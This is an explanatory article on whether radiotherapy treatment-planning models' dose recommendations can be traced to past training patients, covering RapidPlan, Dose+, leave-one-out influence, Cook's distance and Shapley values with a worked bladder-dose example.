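# Can a treatment-planning model's recommendation be traced to the patients it was trained on?

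## What does a treatment-planning model learn from past patients?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation. More than half of people with cancer receive it at some point, according to Chow's 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*. Every patient needs a treatment plan, which specifies the machine settings that deliver the prescribed dose to the tumour and as little as possible to the healthy tissue around it. Human planners used to work out each plan from scratch. Many clinics now start from the output of a treatment-planning model, which learns from past patients' treatments and proposes all or part of a treatment for a new patient.

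The model's recommendation doesn't come with a list of the past patients who influenced it. What such a list could contain depends on what the model learned from those patients and when in planning it is used.

### One patient, from scan to approval

A man whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate lies in the treatment position while a CT scanner images his pelvis. His radiation oncologist outlines the target on the scan, along with the organs at risk, which are the healthy organs near the tumour that the plan should spare. These are mainly the rectum and bladder, followed by the heads of the thigh bones and the penile bulb. The target also gets a safety margin, because the prostate moves and the patient's position varies from day to day. The planning directive used in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) sets this margin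 at 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm everywhere else.

The next step is the prescription, and for a patient like him the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy dose fractionation* recommends 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in 20 sessions over four weeks. The directive that Court and colleagues used sets limits based on that dose. The median dose in the target must be within 1% of 60 Gy. No more than half of the rectum, and ideally no more than 38%, may receive 40 Gy or more, and no more than 3% may receive the full 60 Gy. The target and rectum limits conflict because the margin brings the high-dose region right up to the rectal wall.

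The radiation source travels round the patient in an arc while motorised tungsten leaves open and close to shape the beam. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated planning for head-and-neck cancer, divides each arc into 179 control points, each with its own angle, leaf positions and dose rate. Rather than set these by hand, planners give a list of dose objectives to an optimiser, a search algorithm in the planning software, which adjusts the settings until the computed dose is as close to the objectives as it can get. They then look at the result, tighten one objective, relax another and run it again. Choosing the objectives is hard because the lowest achievable rectal dose, for example, depends on the patient's anatomy, and no table lists it. Todd McNutt, a physicist who led the development of a commercial planning model called Plan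 AI, told Freeman in *Todd McNutt* that "nobody really knows what the right objectives even are".

To judge a plan, planners read its dose-volume histogram (DVH), a curve showing what share of an organ receives at least each dose. The rectum's curve starts at 100% and falls as the dose rises. A plan meets a limit of 50% at 40 Gy if the curve is at or below 50% at that dose. The DVH doesn't show where in the organ the dose lands, so two plans with identical DVHs can have hot spots in different places. Clinicians therefore also look at the dose map. When both look right, the oncologist approves the plan and a medical physicist checks it. Stanford tells its patients that planning takes about a week.

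### Where the model comes in

The model runs after the contours and prescription are set and before the optimiser, and it supplies the objectives that nobody knows. Products differ in what they output. RapidPlan, part of Varian's planning system, predicts a DVH for each organ and derives objectives from it. Dose+, from the Finnish company MVision AI, predicts a dose for every voxel, one of the small cubes that make up the scan. Piliero, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative assessment of deep learning and knowledge-based dose prediction models*, tested both on 20 prostate patients and stress that a Dose+ prediction is not a plan that any machine could deliver. Plan AI returns optimiser settings. A script uploads the scan and contours, and the planning system retrieves objectives for that patient. In each case, an optimiser still has to find the leaf positions.

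What can be traced to past patients depends on how the optimiser uses the predicted dose. In the system that Boyer-Chammard and colleagues built, the optimiser penalises a voxel of healthy tissue only when its dose exceeds the prediction, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. For the target, it ignores the prediction and aims for the prescribed dose. Other terms keep the leaf movements within the machine's limits. Past patients therefore influence how strongly the optimiser spares healthy organs, while the protocol sets the tumour dose.

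The finished plan can also differ somewhat from the prediction. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of many prediction models in which the accuracy of the predicted dose correlated only moderately (0.5 to 0.62) with the quality of the resulting plan. In Piliero's department, planners then adjusted the objectives by hand. So one could hope to trace only the model's own output to past patients, because the delivered plan also reflects the optimiser's compromises and the planner's edits.

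### Cases, parameters and a loss

Earlier attempts at automation used hand-written if-then rules, which did not handle the variety of human anatomy well, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*. Developers instead fit treatment-planning models to training cases, each of which is one past patient's record, including the treatment given. In the two head-and-neck datasets used in *On Factors that Influence Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction* (Gao, Mody and colleagues, 2025), each case contains a planning scan, the contours of the targets and organs at risk, and the three-dimensional dose from the plan. The cases do not include whether the tumour came back or whether the patient could still swallow a year later.

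The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a neural network starts from more or less arbitrary parameters. The program predicts the dose for a training case, measures the error, called the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and moves on to the next case. Gao and colleagues' basic loss is the mean absolute error, which is the difference between predicted and planned dose at each voxel, ignoring sign, averaged over all voxels. They let training run for up to 1,000 passes through the data. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the network can predict a dose for a new patient without consulting any past patient's record. Each past patient remains in the network only as a contribution to parameters that every other patient also helped to set.

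Three kinds of treatment-planning model use past patients' data in different ways. A regression model fits a formula that links a few measurements of anatomy, such as how much of the rectum lies close to the target, to the dose the organ received. A retrieval system keeps the old records, looks up patients who resemble the new one, and predicts the dose directly from a past patient's images and plan (an atlas). A neural network works from the scan and contours themselves and may have a very large number of parameters. The backbone of the model described in *Any2Any 3D Diffusion Models with Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1.3 billion. Chow rates planning models built on hand-chosen measurements as clinically mature and neural-network dose prediction as still emerging.

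### A record of what the clinic did

The dose in a training case is usually the dose a clinic delivered. It passed review, but nobody established that it was the best dose for that patient. *Systematic implementation of rapidplan for prostate cancer* points out that plan quality depends heavily on the operator, and that a plan can satisfy every dose limit without being optimal. A model fitted to such plans reproduces the planners' habits as well as their skill. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* says that planning models often learn an institution's preferences, which are not necessarily best everywhere.

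Clinics want this to some extent. *Demo* (2025) notes that RapidPlan's users have to train their own models to reflect local guidelines and preferences. But two models can therefore give different recommendations for the same man, for reasons unrelated to him.

Piliero and colleagues compared predictions from two models, RapidPlan and Dose+. Their department had trained its RapidPlan model on 40 of its own approved plans, while Dose+ came from outside the department and was trained on data from several institutions. RapidPlan's predictions were close to the plans the clinic had delivered. Dose+ predicted a mean dose to the pudendal arteries, which supply the penis, that was 15 Gy higher at the median. It also predicted that more than half of the arteries' volume would receive over 30 Gy, compared with less than a tenth in the delivered plans. The researchers think this is probably because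 the arteries were not outlined in the Dose+ training data, so the model could not learn to spare them.

RapidPlan's good result is somewhat suspect because the clinic's planners had used the same RapidPlan model to start those 20 plans, so the comparison partly measures the model against its own earlier output. The 15 Gy gap is harder to dismiss because it is the difference between the Dose+ prediction and the dose in plans that patients received.

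### The pull towards the average plan

Besides habit, averaging is a problem with learning from delivered plans, and it results from how the loss is calculated. For example, three past patients with nearly identical anatomy might have had plans that gave the rectum mean doses of 20, 24 and 34 Gy, all with the same tumour coverage. If a model returns one number for that anatomy, it minimises squared error by predicting the mean, 26 Gy, and absolute error by predicting the median, 24 Gy. Neither loss leads to 20 Gy, although one planner showed that it was possible.

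In three dimensions the damage is also visible on the map. Averaging over several acceptable plans blurs the steep fall in dose between target and healthy tissue, Boyer-Chammard and colleagues explain, and that steep fall is most of what makes a plan good. McNutt's complaint about steering by the expected dose is blunter: "every plan you generate will be happy being average". Plan AI predicts both the average dose and the best achievable one, and pushes the optimiser towards the best. (McNutt co-founded the company that first sold it.)

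Other groups change the training cases. Wang and McBeth (2026), in *Iterative Refinement of Radiation Therapy Dose Distribution Prediction*, scored the plans of 550 breast cancer patients, trained a first model, and then retrained in rounds, each time on the higher-scoring half. They report promising early improvements in the predicted plans. But in their data, scores appeared to vary with the difficulty of the anatomy as well as the quality of the planning. Cutting the lower-scoring half may therefore remove difficult patients along with careless plans. The model would then have trained on few cases similar to a difficult new patient.

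Developers can also keep the same patients and replace their plans. Piliero's department re-planned its training set with a first version of its model and trained the final version on the results. *Critical assessment of knowledge-based models for craniospinal irradiation of paediatric patients* describes a similar process for children who need radiation to the brain and spine. A model trained on 87 cases guided the re-planning of 60 of them, an experienced planner adjusted the results, and the 60 new plans were used to train another model. *Automating RT Planning at Scale* (2025) goes further and uses software to generate the training plans. The resulting public dataset has a single consistent planning style, and Boyer-Chammard and colleagues note that its plans had no clinical approval.

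Wang, Li and colleagues kept the same plans but changed the training goal. After ordinary training, they added a second round that rewarded doses with high scores on a clinical scorecard, a weighted sum of points for covering the target and sparing each organ. On the test set, the average score rose from 135.36 to 137.55, but the predicted doses were no closer to the reference plans, with voxel error still at 1.93 Gy.

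These practices may well be good for patients, but they make it harder to find the cases behind a recommendation. A re-planned case pairs a real person's anatomy with a dose that person never received. A scorecard reward changes the output through a formula that somebody wrote, so past patients explain only part of the output. The cases that did matter may also be unexpected. Wang, Li and colleagues started with a network that other developers had trained on ordinary video, tuned it on head-and-neck and lung plans, and then adapted it with 5,100 prostate plans. On prostate cases, its error was 1.01 Gy, against 1.37 Gy for the next best model they tested. If our patient's clinic used such a model, plans for people with lung cancer would have helped shape the dose to his rectum.

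### Questions about features and questions about patients

His oncologist may also offer him hormone therapy, for which the Royal College of Radiologists discusses courses ranging from 6 to 36 months, depending on risk. A model that recommended a course would return a number of months, and a model for surgery would return a choice of operation, or a yes or no. With a radiotherapy proposal, a physicist can look at the dose to the rectum and see that something is wrong, whoever the training patients were. Such checks can provide part of what people want from tracing, but neither a number of months nor a choice of operation comes with a dose map to inspect. The old records are also harder to interpret, because earlier doctors often chose a drug or an operation for reasons, such as frailty or a patient's own wishes, that never reached the database.

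When clinicians ask why a model proposed something, the explanations they get usually concern features of the new patient. Gao and colleagues studied how such features affect dose prediction in general by training separate models on different inputs. Adding the contours of targets and organs to the scan improved accuracy by 57.4% to 86.8% over the scan alone. A single recommendation is commonly explained with a heat map that marks the parts of the scan to which the output is most sensitive. To make one, an analyst keeps the trained model fixed and examines how its output responds to the new patient's data.

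Asking which past patients mattered means keeping the new patient fixed and varying the training set instead. For example, would the model have proposed a different rectal dose if the developers had refitted it without one man treated in 2019? A heat map cannot answer that. It might correctly show that the model's output depended on the strip of tissue between the prostate and rectum, but the oncologist still would not know whether the dose proposed there came from ten patients at the same hospital or several hundred in another country.

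## What would it mean to trace a recommendation to a training case?

A proposed dose can "come from" a past patient in four senses: the patient is in the training set (provenance), the patient resembles the new one (similarity), the patient's dose accounts for part of the predicted dose (share), or the model might have predicted something else without that patient (influence). These senses can give very different results. In the five-patient example below, two past patients are equally similar to the new one, yet removing one of them changes the prediction nearly 300 times as much as removing the other.

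### Four senses of tracing

Provenance is the record of where the training cases came from, who chose them and how the developers prepared them. It narrows down which cases could have influenced a model, because a case can do so only if somebody used it in training, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). The record also has to go back far enough to include patients who affected the training set without being in it. In the craniospinal work described earlier, 27 of the original patients are missing from the second training set, but their treatments helped to shape the re-planned cases in it.

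A hospital can look for similar patients without involving the model. It could search its archive using some chosen measure, such as the volume of bladder close to the target, and show the closest match's plan beside the recommendation, even if the developers had never seen his record. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) lists showing representative cases and tracing a prediction to influential training cases as different forms of explanation by example. Pointing to a similar patient still feels natural as an explanation because, as the paper notes, people often justify decisions by citing a familiar case.

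A training case's share is its weight in the output. Many models' predictions equal a weighted sum of the training outcomes, which here are the doses that past patients received. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) recovers these weights for several kinds of model, including regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. The paper is about economic forecasting, so each training case is a past period. All its models' inflation forecasts for the third quarter of 2020 fell below the actual 4.5%, some as low as −5%. The recovered weights show that this happened because the models relied heavily on the recession of 2008, when oil prices had also dropped sharply. An economist who sees that precedent can reject it. The researchers expect little from the method on large datasets with no order in time, because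 there are too many weights and no familiar history to help interpret them. Patient records are often closer to that kind of data.

Influence is how much the recommendation would change if the developers removed or changed a training case and refitted the model. The simplest version is the leave-one-out effect, for which they remove exactly one case:

leave-one-out effect = prediction without the case − prediction with all cases

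A positive value means the predicted dose rises when the model is retrained without the patient. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this method, leave-one-out retraining, the conceptual gold standard, and Hammoudeh and Lowd think even laypeople can understand it.

Measuring the effect of every case this way can also take a lot of computing, because developers have to fit the model once on the full set and then once without each case. A regression on 40 plans needs 41 fits, which a computer finishes almost at once. For the network that Wang, Li and colleagues adapted with 5,100 prostate plans, covering those plans alone would take 5,101 training runs. Influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the effect without refitting, exist largely for this reason. Even with unlimited computing, training randomness (the variation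 between networks trained on the same cases with different starting values or case order) can hide the effect of one patient.

### Choosing what to trace, and to whom

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks tracing into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, which training entities to credit, and how to measure the connection. Share and influence differ only in how they measure the connection.

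A dose prediction contains a number for every voxel, so an analyst has to reduce "the recommendation" to a quantity such as the mean bladder dose before calculating a past patient's share of it or influence on it. The choice of quantity matters because a patient who strongly affected the predicted bladder dose may have had almost no effect on the predicted dose to the heads of the thigh bones.

Researchers often ask which training cases reduced the model's error on the new case, but nobody can calculate that error for a patient who has no plan yet. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes an alternative, which is to directly compare the predictions of models trained with and without a past case. This gives a clinic the size of the change in gray, but doesn't show whether the case made the prediction better or worse. If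 removing a past patient raises the predicted bladder dose by 5 Gy, including him may have helped the model learn to spare the bladder, or it may have led the model to predict a dose too low for any planner to achieve.

A recommendation is usually traced to a single case, but it can also be traced to a group of cases or a whole dataset. In radiotherapy, the natural groups are cases from the same hospital, planner or treatment period.

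### Five past patients

Suppose a clinic fits a straight line to five past patients, with made-up numbers. For each patient it knows the volume of bladder near the target and the mean dose that the bladder received. Least squares, the usual method, chooses the line with the smallest total squared error:

mean bladder dose = 18.64 + 0.324 × volume near the target

A new patient has 60 cm³ of bladder near the target, so the line predicts 38.08 Gy. The same prediction is also a weighted sum of the five past doses:

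0.08 × 20 + 0.12 × 25 + 0.16 × 28 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.44 × 50 = 38.08 Gy

The weights depend only on the volumes. The average past volume is 40 cm³, and the squared differences from that average add up to 5,000. For a past patient with volume *x*, the weight is

1/5 + (60 − 40) × (*x* − 40) ÷ 5,000

Each of the five past patients starts with a weight of one fifth. Because the new patient is above the average, the weights of past patients above the average increase and the weights of those below it decrease.

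| Bladder near target (cm³) | Mean bladder dose (Gy) | Weight | Weight × dose (Gy) | Change in prediction if removed (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.08 | 1.60 | +0.24 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.12 | 3.00 | +0.02 |
| 30 | 28 | 0.16 | 4.48 | +0.07 |
| 40 | 35 | 0.20 | 7.00 | −0.85 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.00 | +5.72 |

The patient with 40 cm³ is the most similar to the new patient and has a weight of 0.20. The patient with 100 cm³ is twice as far from the new patient but has a weight of 0.44. The patient with 20 cm³ is as far from the new patient as the one with 100 cm³, in the other direction, but has a weight of only 0.12.

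The last column doesn't require any refitting, because linear regression has an exact formula for removal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, trace it to statistical work of the 1970s (Cook's distance, a common check on fitted regressions, comes from the same work). In the terms used here, it is

change = weight × (fitted dose − actual dose) ÷ (1 − leverage)

The fitted dose is what the line gives for the past patient himself. Leverage measures how unusual a training case's inputs are, and so how strongly the case can pull the line. In this example it is 1/5 + (*x* − 40)² ÷ 5,000, which gives 0.20 for the 40 cm³ patient and 0.92 for the 100 cm³ patient. The maximum is 1. So the two removals work out as

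40 cm³ patient: 0.20 × (31.60 − 35) ÷ 0.80 = −0.85 Gy

100 cm³ patient: 0.44 × (51.04 − 50) ÷ 0.08 = +5.72 Gy

The most similar patient has much less influence on the prediction than the 100 cm³ patient, who had the highest dose of the five and accounts for 22 of the 38.08 Gy. Yet including him lowers the new patient's predicted dose from 43.80 to 38.08 Gy. A line fitted to the other four patients rises by 0.48 Gy per cm³ and gives a dose of 63 Gy at 100 cm³. He received 50 Gy, so including him flattens the line.

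Changing his record has a different effect from removing it. If the clinic re-planned his treatment and lowered his mean bladder dose from 50 to 45 Gy, the prediction would fall by 0.44 × 5 = 2.2 Gy. We can't say whether he raises or lowers the new patient's predicted dose until we specify the change to his record.

### How far the example generalises

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives much the same formula for estimates of treatment effects and also concludes that a large weight alone does not make a case influential. The case must also have a sizeable residual (the gap between actual and fitted outcome) or high leverage. Its real-data example is a study of a job-training programme with 185 participants and 2,490 non-participants. One common way of running the regression gave a large negative weight to a non-participant who had earned more than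 $150,000 in 1975, and three people were highly influential. Straight-line models are prone to this because they assume the same trend holds everywhere, which makes a very distant case informative.

Negative weights can occur in the bladder example too. For a new patient with 80 cm³ near the target, the weight of the 10 cm³ patient would be −0.04, so a higher dose in his old plan would slightly lower the new prediction. The weights still add up to 1, but calling them percentages would be misleading. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) asks what a person with a weight of −1 would mean.

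Other models distribute the weights differently. A random forest's weights are never negative and add up to 1, according to *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024), so its prediction can't fall outside the range of past outcomes. A model that copied the dose of the nearest patient would give the 40 cm³ patient all the weight and predict 35 Gy. Shares therefore describe how a particular model uses the past patients, and a different model fitted to the same five could have quite different shares.

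Five cases are also very few. The average leverage in a regression is the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of cases, which is 2/5 here and would be 2/40 with 40 patients. Removing one of 40 patients would usually change a prediction much less. But an unusual patient can still dominate a prediction in a larger set if no other patient is similar on the features that matter for it. Bacha and George construct an extreme case with two input features, in which only one training case has a nonzero value on the second. If a new case is nonzero only on that feature, its whole prediction comes from that one training case, however many others there are.

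### When patients overlap

Suppose the 100 cm³ patient is in the training set twice, perhaps because the clinic entered his record twice or treated another man with nearly the same anatomy and plan. The prediction falls only slightly, from 38.08 to 37.84 Gy. Each copy has a weight of about 0.23.

Removing one copy changes the prediction by 0.24 Gy, while removing both changes it by 5.96 Gy. One copy alone affects the prediction almost as much as both together, so neither seems to matter while the other is still there. Testing each copy separately and adding the results would give 0.48 Gy, about a twelfth of the real effect.

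The 5.96 Gy is the pair's group influence, the change in the recommendation when the developers remove several cases together and refit the model. For *c* identical copies in a linear regression, each with leverage *h*, Hu and colleagues prove that

effect of removing all copies ÷ effect of removing one = *c*(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *ch*)

With two copies and a leverage of 0.479 each, the ratio is 25. The ratio is always greater than the number of copies and grows without limit as *h* approaches 1/*c*.

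Adding the individual scores of two redundant patients can give too large or too small a total, depending on the starting set. With only the four other patients in the training set, adding either copy lowers the prediction by 5.72 Gy. Those two effects sum to 11.44 Gy, but adding both copies lowers the prediction by only 5.96 Gy. If the scores instead come from removing each copy from the full set, their sum is far too small. Some accounts of redundancy warn only of totals that are too large and others only of totals that are too small, while Heo and colleagues describe both errors.

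The effects of different cases can also offset each other. Removing the 40 and 100 cm³ patients together from the original five raises the prediction by 2.25 Gy, less than the 5.72 Gy from removing the 100 cm³ patient alone. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. Choi, Heo and colleagues point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) that, for a larger group, a total near zero might mean that none of its members has much effect, or that several have large effects in opposite directions. They found that the standard estimate, which adds up individual scores, tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' effects varied more.

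These problems also arise in models more complex than a straight line. Heo and colleagues compared estimates of group influence with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to a small image-recognition network. In all six, an estimate that allowed for interactions between pairs of cases ranked the groups substantially better than adding up individual influences did. None of these tests involved treatment plans, but one would expect redundancy in a prostate model trained on thousands of similar plans. Removing any one man might change almost nothing because hundreds of similar cases would remain, but that wouldn't mean those men had no influence on the recommendation.

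### Dividing the effect among individuals

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide a joint effect among training cases. A case's value is the average change in the result when it is added to each possible subset of the other cases, with equal weight for each subset size.

In a simplified calculation, the other four patients stay in the training set and only the two copies are added, one after the other. The copy added first lowers the prediction by 5.72 Gy, and the copy added second lowers it by another 0.24 Gy. Averaged over both orders, each copy lowers the prediction by 2.98 Gy, so together they account for the full 5.96 Gy. A complete calculation would also vary which of the other four patients are in the training set.

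Deng and colleagues list the properties that make this approach attractive. Cases that contribute equally to every subset get equal values, a case that never changes anything gets zero, and the values add up to the total. These properties matter for paying people fairly for their data, which is the aim of much of the research. An exact calculation for 40 patients can involve about 1.1 trillion subsets, so in practice researchers sample some of them. The result is also harder to interpret than a leave-one-out effect. No single addition or removal in the example changes the prediction by 2.98 Gy. The value is an average over training sets that nobody would use, so it doesn't tell an oncologist what would happen without a particular patient.

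### Which question needs which sense

An oncologist who asks whether the developers trained the model on men treated like her patient, with the same organs outlined, needs the training data's provenance, not a calculation on the individual recommendation. For example, Piliero and colleagues suspect that nobody outlined the pudendal arteries in the Dose+ training data. Provenance records would be a more direct way to find out than ranking training patients by their influence on a recommendation.

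If she wants to know whether 38 Gy to the bladder is realistic for this anatomy, similar cases are more useful because she can open the old plans and see what planners achieved. Those patients need not have been in the training set, since she is checking the proposal against past plans rather than asking how the model arrived at it.

Share helps when she suspects the prediction depends on very few people. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* recommends the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights (ignoring minus signs) divided by the sum of their squares. For the five bladder patients, it is about 3.6. A low figure in a large training set would be a reason to look at the patients with the largest weights.

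Influence is for questions about error and removal. If an audit finds that the 100 cm³ patient's bladder contour was wrong, the leave-one-out effect gives the prediction without him, and refitting with the corrected contour gives the prediction the clinic should have had. If the audit finds that one hospital outlined bladders wrongly for a year, the developers need the group influence of all the affected patients, which they should find by removing or correcting those cases together and refitting. The effect of each case alone could be small even when the combined error is serious.

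## Can the regression models in commercial planning software be traced?

RapidPlan, the Varian product that predicts a dose-volume histogram (DVH) for each organ, is one of the easier treatment-planning models to trace. Its central step is a linear regression on a few dozen to a couple of hundred past plans, so anyone who holds those plans can remove one, refit the model and see how the prediction changes. Tracing gets harder once an optimiser and a planner have turned the prediction into a treatment. A hospital that imports a model without its training cases can't trace its predictions to them.

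### From contours to objectives

RapidPlan fits a separate regression for each organ and needs at least 20 plans to train a model. In *Dosimetry and efficiency comparison of knowledge-based and manual planning*, Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had to add three plans to their first 20 because three patients' right lenses were too small to evaluate.

*Creation of knowledge‐based planning models intended for large scale distribution* (Alpuche Aviles, Cordero Marcos and colleagues, 2018) describes how RapidPlan first divides the organ into four regions. One lies outside the beams, one receives only the radiation that leaks through the closed leaves, one overlaps the target, and the rest is in the beams but outside the target. In the overlap, the target takes priority and past patients' curves look much alike, so RapidPlan uses their mean and standard deviation. It uses regression for the in-field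 region, which differs most between patients and offers the most room to spare tissue.

A DVH has too many points to predict each one separately from a few dozen cases. RapidPlan therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the few curve shapes that account for most of the differences between past DVHs. Each past curve can be written as the average curve plus some amount of each shape, and these amounts are its scores. If the first shape represented more dose everywhere, a patient whose rectum had received a lot of dose would have a high first score.

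The software compresses the anatomy in the same way. It roughly estimates the organ's dose from the target's shape, the prescribed dose and the beam arrangement, makes a histogram of that estimate and reduces the histogram to scores. A stepwise regression then predicts the DVH scores from these geometry scores and a few other measurements, such as the organ's volume and the percentage of it that overlaps the target. "Stepwise" means the program adds or drops measurements one at a time, depending on whether they improve the fit.

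For a new patient, RapidPlan takes the same measurements, predicts the scores, rebuilds the in-field curve and combines it with the other regions. This produces a range with an upper and a lower DVH. The software turns the range into objectives, often a line just below the lower edge. Fogliata, Cozzi and colleagues (2019), in *RapidPlan knowledge based planning*, give this placement as one reason RapidPlan's plans are often better than the plans it learned from.

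The removal formula from the bladder example would give a past patient's exact leave-one-out effect on a predicted score if the curve shapes and the chosen measurements stayed fixed. But removing a patient also changes the average curve and the shapes a little, and it can change which measurements the stepwise procedure picks. Alpuche Aviles and colleagues found single plans that made the regression use extra variables. Refitting the whole model without the patient is therefore safer. A regression has no random starting values, so any difference in the prediction comes from removing that patient.

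### Cook's distance

RapidPlan already does a version of this for the person building a model. Among its statistics is Cook's distance, which Nakamura, Okuhata and colleagues (2021), in *An updating approach for knowledge‐based planning models to improve plan quality*, describe as a summary of how much all the regression's values change when one plan is removed. In symbols,

Cook's distance = sum of squared changes in the fitted values ÷ (number of coefficients × residual variance)

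The residual variance is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. For the five bladder patients it is 16.32 ÷ 3 = 5.44. Removing the 100 cm³ patient changes all five fitted doses, and the squares of those changes add up to 155.5. His Cook's distance is therefore 155.5 ÷ (2 × 5.44), or about 14.3, compared with 0.33 for the 40 cm³ patient.

Most of that 14.3 comes from the change in the man's own fitted dose, which rises by 11.96 Gy when he is left out. The square of that change is 143 of the 155.5. A case can therefore have a large effect on the model but almost none on a particular recommendation. Leaving him out raises the prediction by 5.72 Gy for the new patient with 60 cm³ of bladder near the target, but by only 0.26 Gy for a new patient with 25 cm³. Leaving out the 40 cm³ patient, whose Cook's distance is only 0.33, has a larger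 effect on that second prediction, lowering it by 0.85 Gy.

Duplicates hide influence here, as they do with the leave-one-out effect. If the clinic enters the 100 cm³ patient twice, each copy has a Cook's distance of only about 0.06.

There is no agreed cut-off. Alpuche Aviles and colleagues looked closely at cases above roughly 3. *Implementation and Dosimetric Evaluation of a Knowledge‐Based IMRT Model*, a 2026 paper on left-sided breast cancer, uses a cut-off of 10 alongside other statistics. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical method to improve the performance of knowledge-based VMAT planning*, removed only organs above 30.

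### What the model builder sees

Varian's analysis software turns such statistics into a list of plans to review. Varian's *Prostate* (2016), the software's report on a model that the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) trained on 105 plans, lists by number the plans to consider removing and those to check for each organ, with reasons. Five bladders are candidates for removal because they "may distort the shape and position of estimated DVHs". Plan 92 is listed for checking because the beams covered 556 cm³ of the patient's bladder, compared with an average of 146 cm³. One of the right thigh bones to check is labelled "Fem prosth RT", which apparently means an artificial hip.

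Some entries need more investigation. Plans 115 and 116 both have a left thigh-bone volume of 269.29 cm³ and a right one of 266.21 cm³, almost four times the average. They are probably two plans for the same man. The report suggests removing both right thigh bones but lists the left ones only as unusually large. Since duplicates can mask each other, a careful builder would also refit the model without the pair.

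A plan on the list can still be sound. Gesundheitsverbund's *RapidPlan*, a guide by physicists at an Austrian hospital group, recommends checking a flagged plan's contours and planning strategy and keeping the plan if both are sound, because an unusual patient adds information about a new situation. Model builders differ widely in how they act on the flags. Fogliata and colleagues reviewed their flagged plans and excluded nothing from a set of 83 patients, while the breast cancer team excluded 15 of 60 plans.

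RapidPlan shows the outlier information in its model configuration window, according to *Can knowledge-based DVH predictions be used for automated, individualized quality assurance*. The person who builds the model uses this window. A planner who applies the finished model gets a predicted range and a set of objectives, and the physician who approves the plan sees the resulting dose. Even with the analysis report, the physician would only learn which cases influenced the model in general. She would need a separate calculation to learn which ones influenced the recommendation for her own patient.

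Recent documents describe much the same arrangement. *KU Unilateral Head and Neck (KU_UniHN) RapidPlan Model Description*, by Tucker, Guida and Gan, presents a model built with version 18.0 of Eclipse, Varian's planning system. They started with 70 plans and cut them to 54 after analysing outliers and scoring plan quality. Their instructions to other hospitals cover contours, beams, objectives and weights, but not how to find which of the 54 plans influenced a new prediction. Version 18.0 may have a display that shows this, but the instructions don't direct users to one.

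### Unusual patients and poor plans

A past patient can be an outlier because of his anatomy or his treatment plan. In *Outlier identification in radiation therapy knowledge-based planning* (2017), Sheng, Ge and colleagues tested the two kinds of outlier separately, using a regression developed at Duke University. Fogliata and colleagues count Duke's work among the foundations of RapidPlan's method.

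To test differences in anatomy, the researchers used data from 37 men treated to the prostate bed (the area left after surgery) and 37 treated to the prostate and the pelvic lymph nodes. They trained a model on one group, added one man from the other, and checked whether his leverage identified him as the outlier. They set the threshold for each man using the other 36 in his group. In the bladder model, leverage identified 34 of the 37 lymph-node patients and 28 of the 37 prostate-bed patients. In the rectum model, it identified 28 and 27, respectively.

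Leverage depends only on anatomy, so it can't detect a careless plan for a patient with ordinary anatomy. To detect such plans, the researchers used the studentised residual, the gap between the actual and fitted values measured in standard deviations. They re-planned 10 prostate patients without trying to spare the organs at risk. The residuals of these plans averaged about 10, well above the cut-off of 3.

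The poor plans did more damage than the unusual patients. Starting from 32 normal cases, a single poor plan significantly increased the prediction error for the rectum, and three did so for the bladder. It took 16 lymph-node patients to significantly worsen the prostate-bed model's bladder predictions, and adding prostate-bed patients to the lymph-node model never had that effect. Sheng and colleagues explain that unusual anatomy mostly tilts the regression line, with little effect in the normal range, whereas a poor plan for a normal patient shifts the line in the range where most new patients fall. A builder who looked only at leverage would therefore miss the more harmful cases. These plans were deliberately extreme, though, so an ordinary careless plan would probably do less harm and be harder to spot.

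In an earlier experiment, in 2016, Delaney and colleagues added poor plans to RapidPlan itself. Alpuche Aviles and colleagues report that this barely changed the model's accuracy, which Delaney's team attributed to the predictions becoming less precise while the objectives were set from the lower edge of the predicted range. Sheng and colleagues say the same experiment showed moderate degradation. Both descriptions could be right if the poor plans mainly raised the upper edge of the range. A past patient would then have influenced the predicted range without much changing the objective sent to the optimiser.

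### Cleaning a model for other hospitals

Alpuche Aviles and colleagues built prostate and head-and-neck models that Varian distributes with RapidPlan. They re-planned each suspicious training case before deciding whether to remove it. If they could lower the dose to the organ without harming the target or another organ, the old plan had been poor, and they replaced it with the new one. If not, the anatomy was unusual, and they removed the case only if it was also influential. They also removed cases that made the regression overfit, so that it described the training set well but might not work for new patients.

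In the prostate model, one rectum had a Cook's distance of 500. Without that plan, the maximum was 27.7, still far above the rough threshold of 3. In the head-and-neck model, action was taken on 7 organs with unusual anatomy, 8 with poor plans and 20 that caused overfitting.

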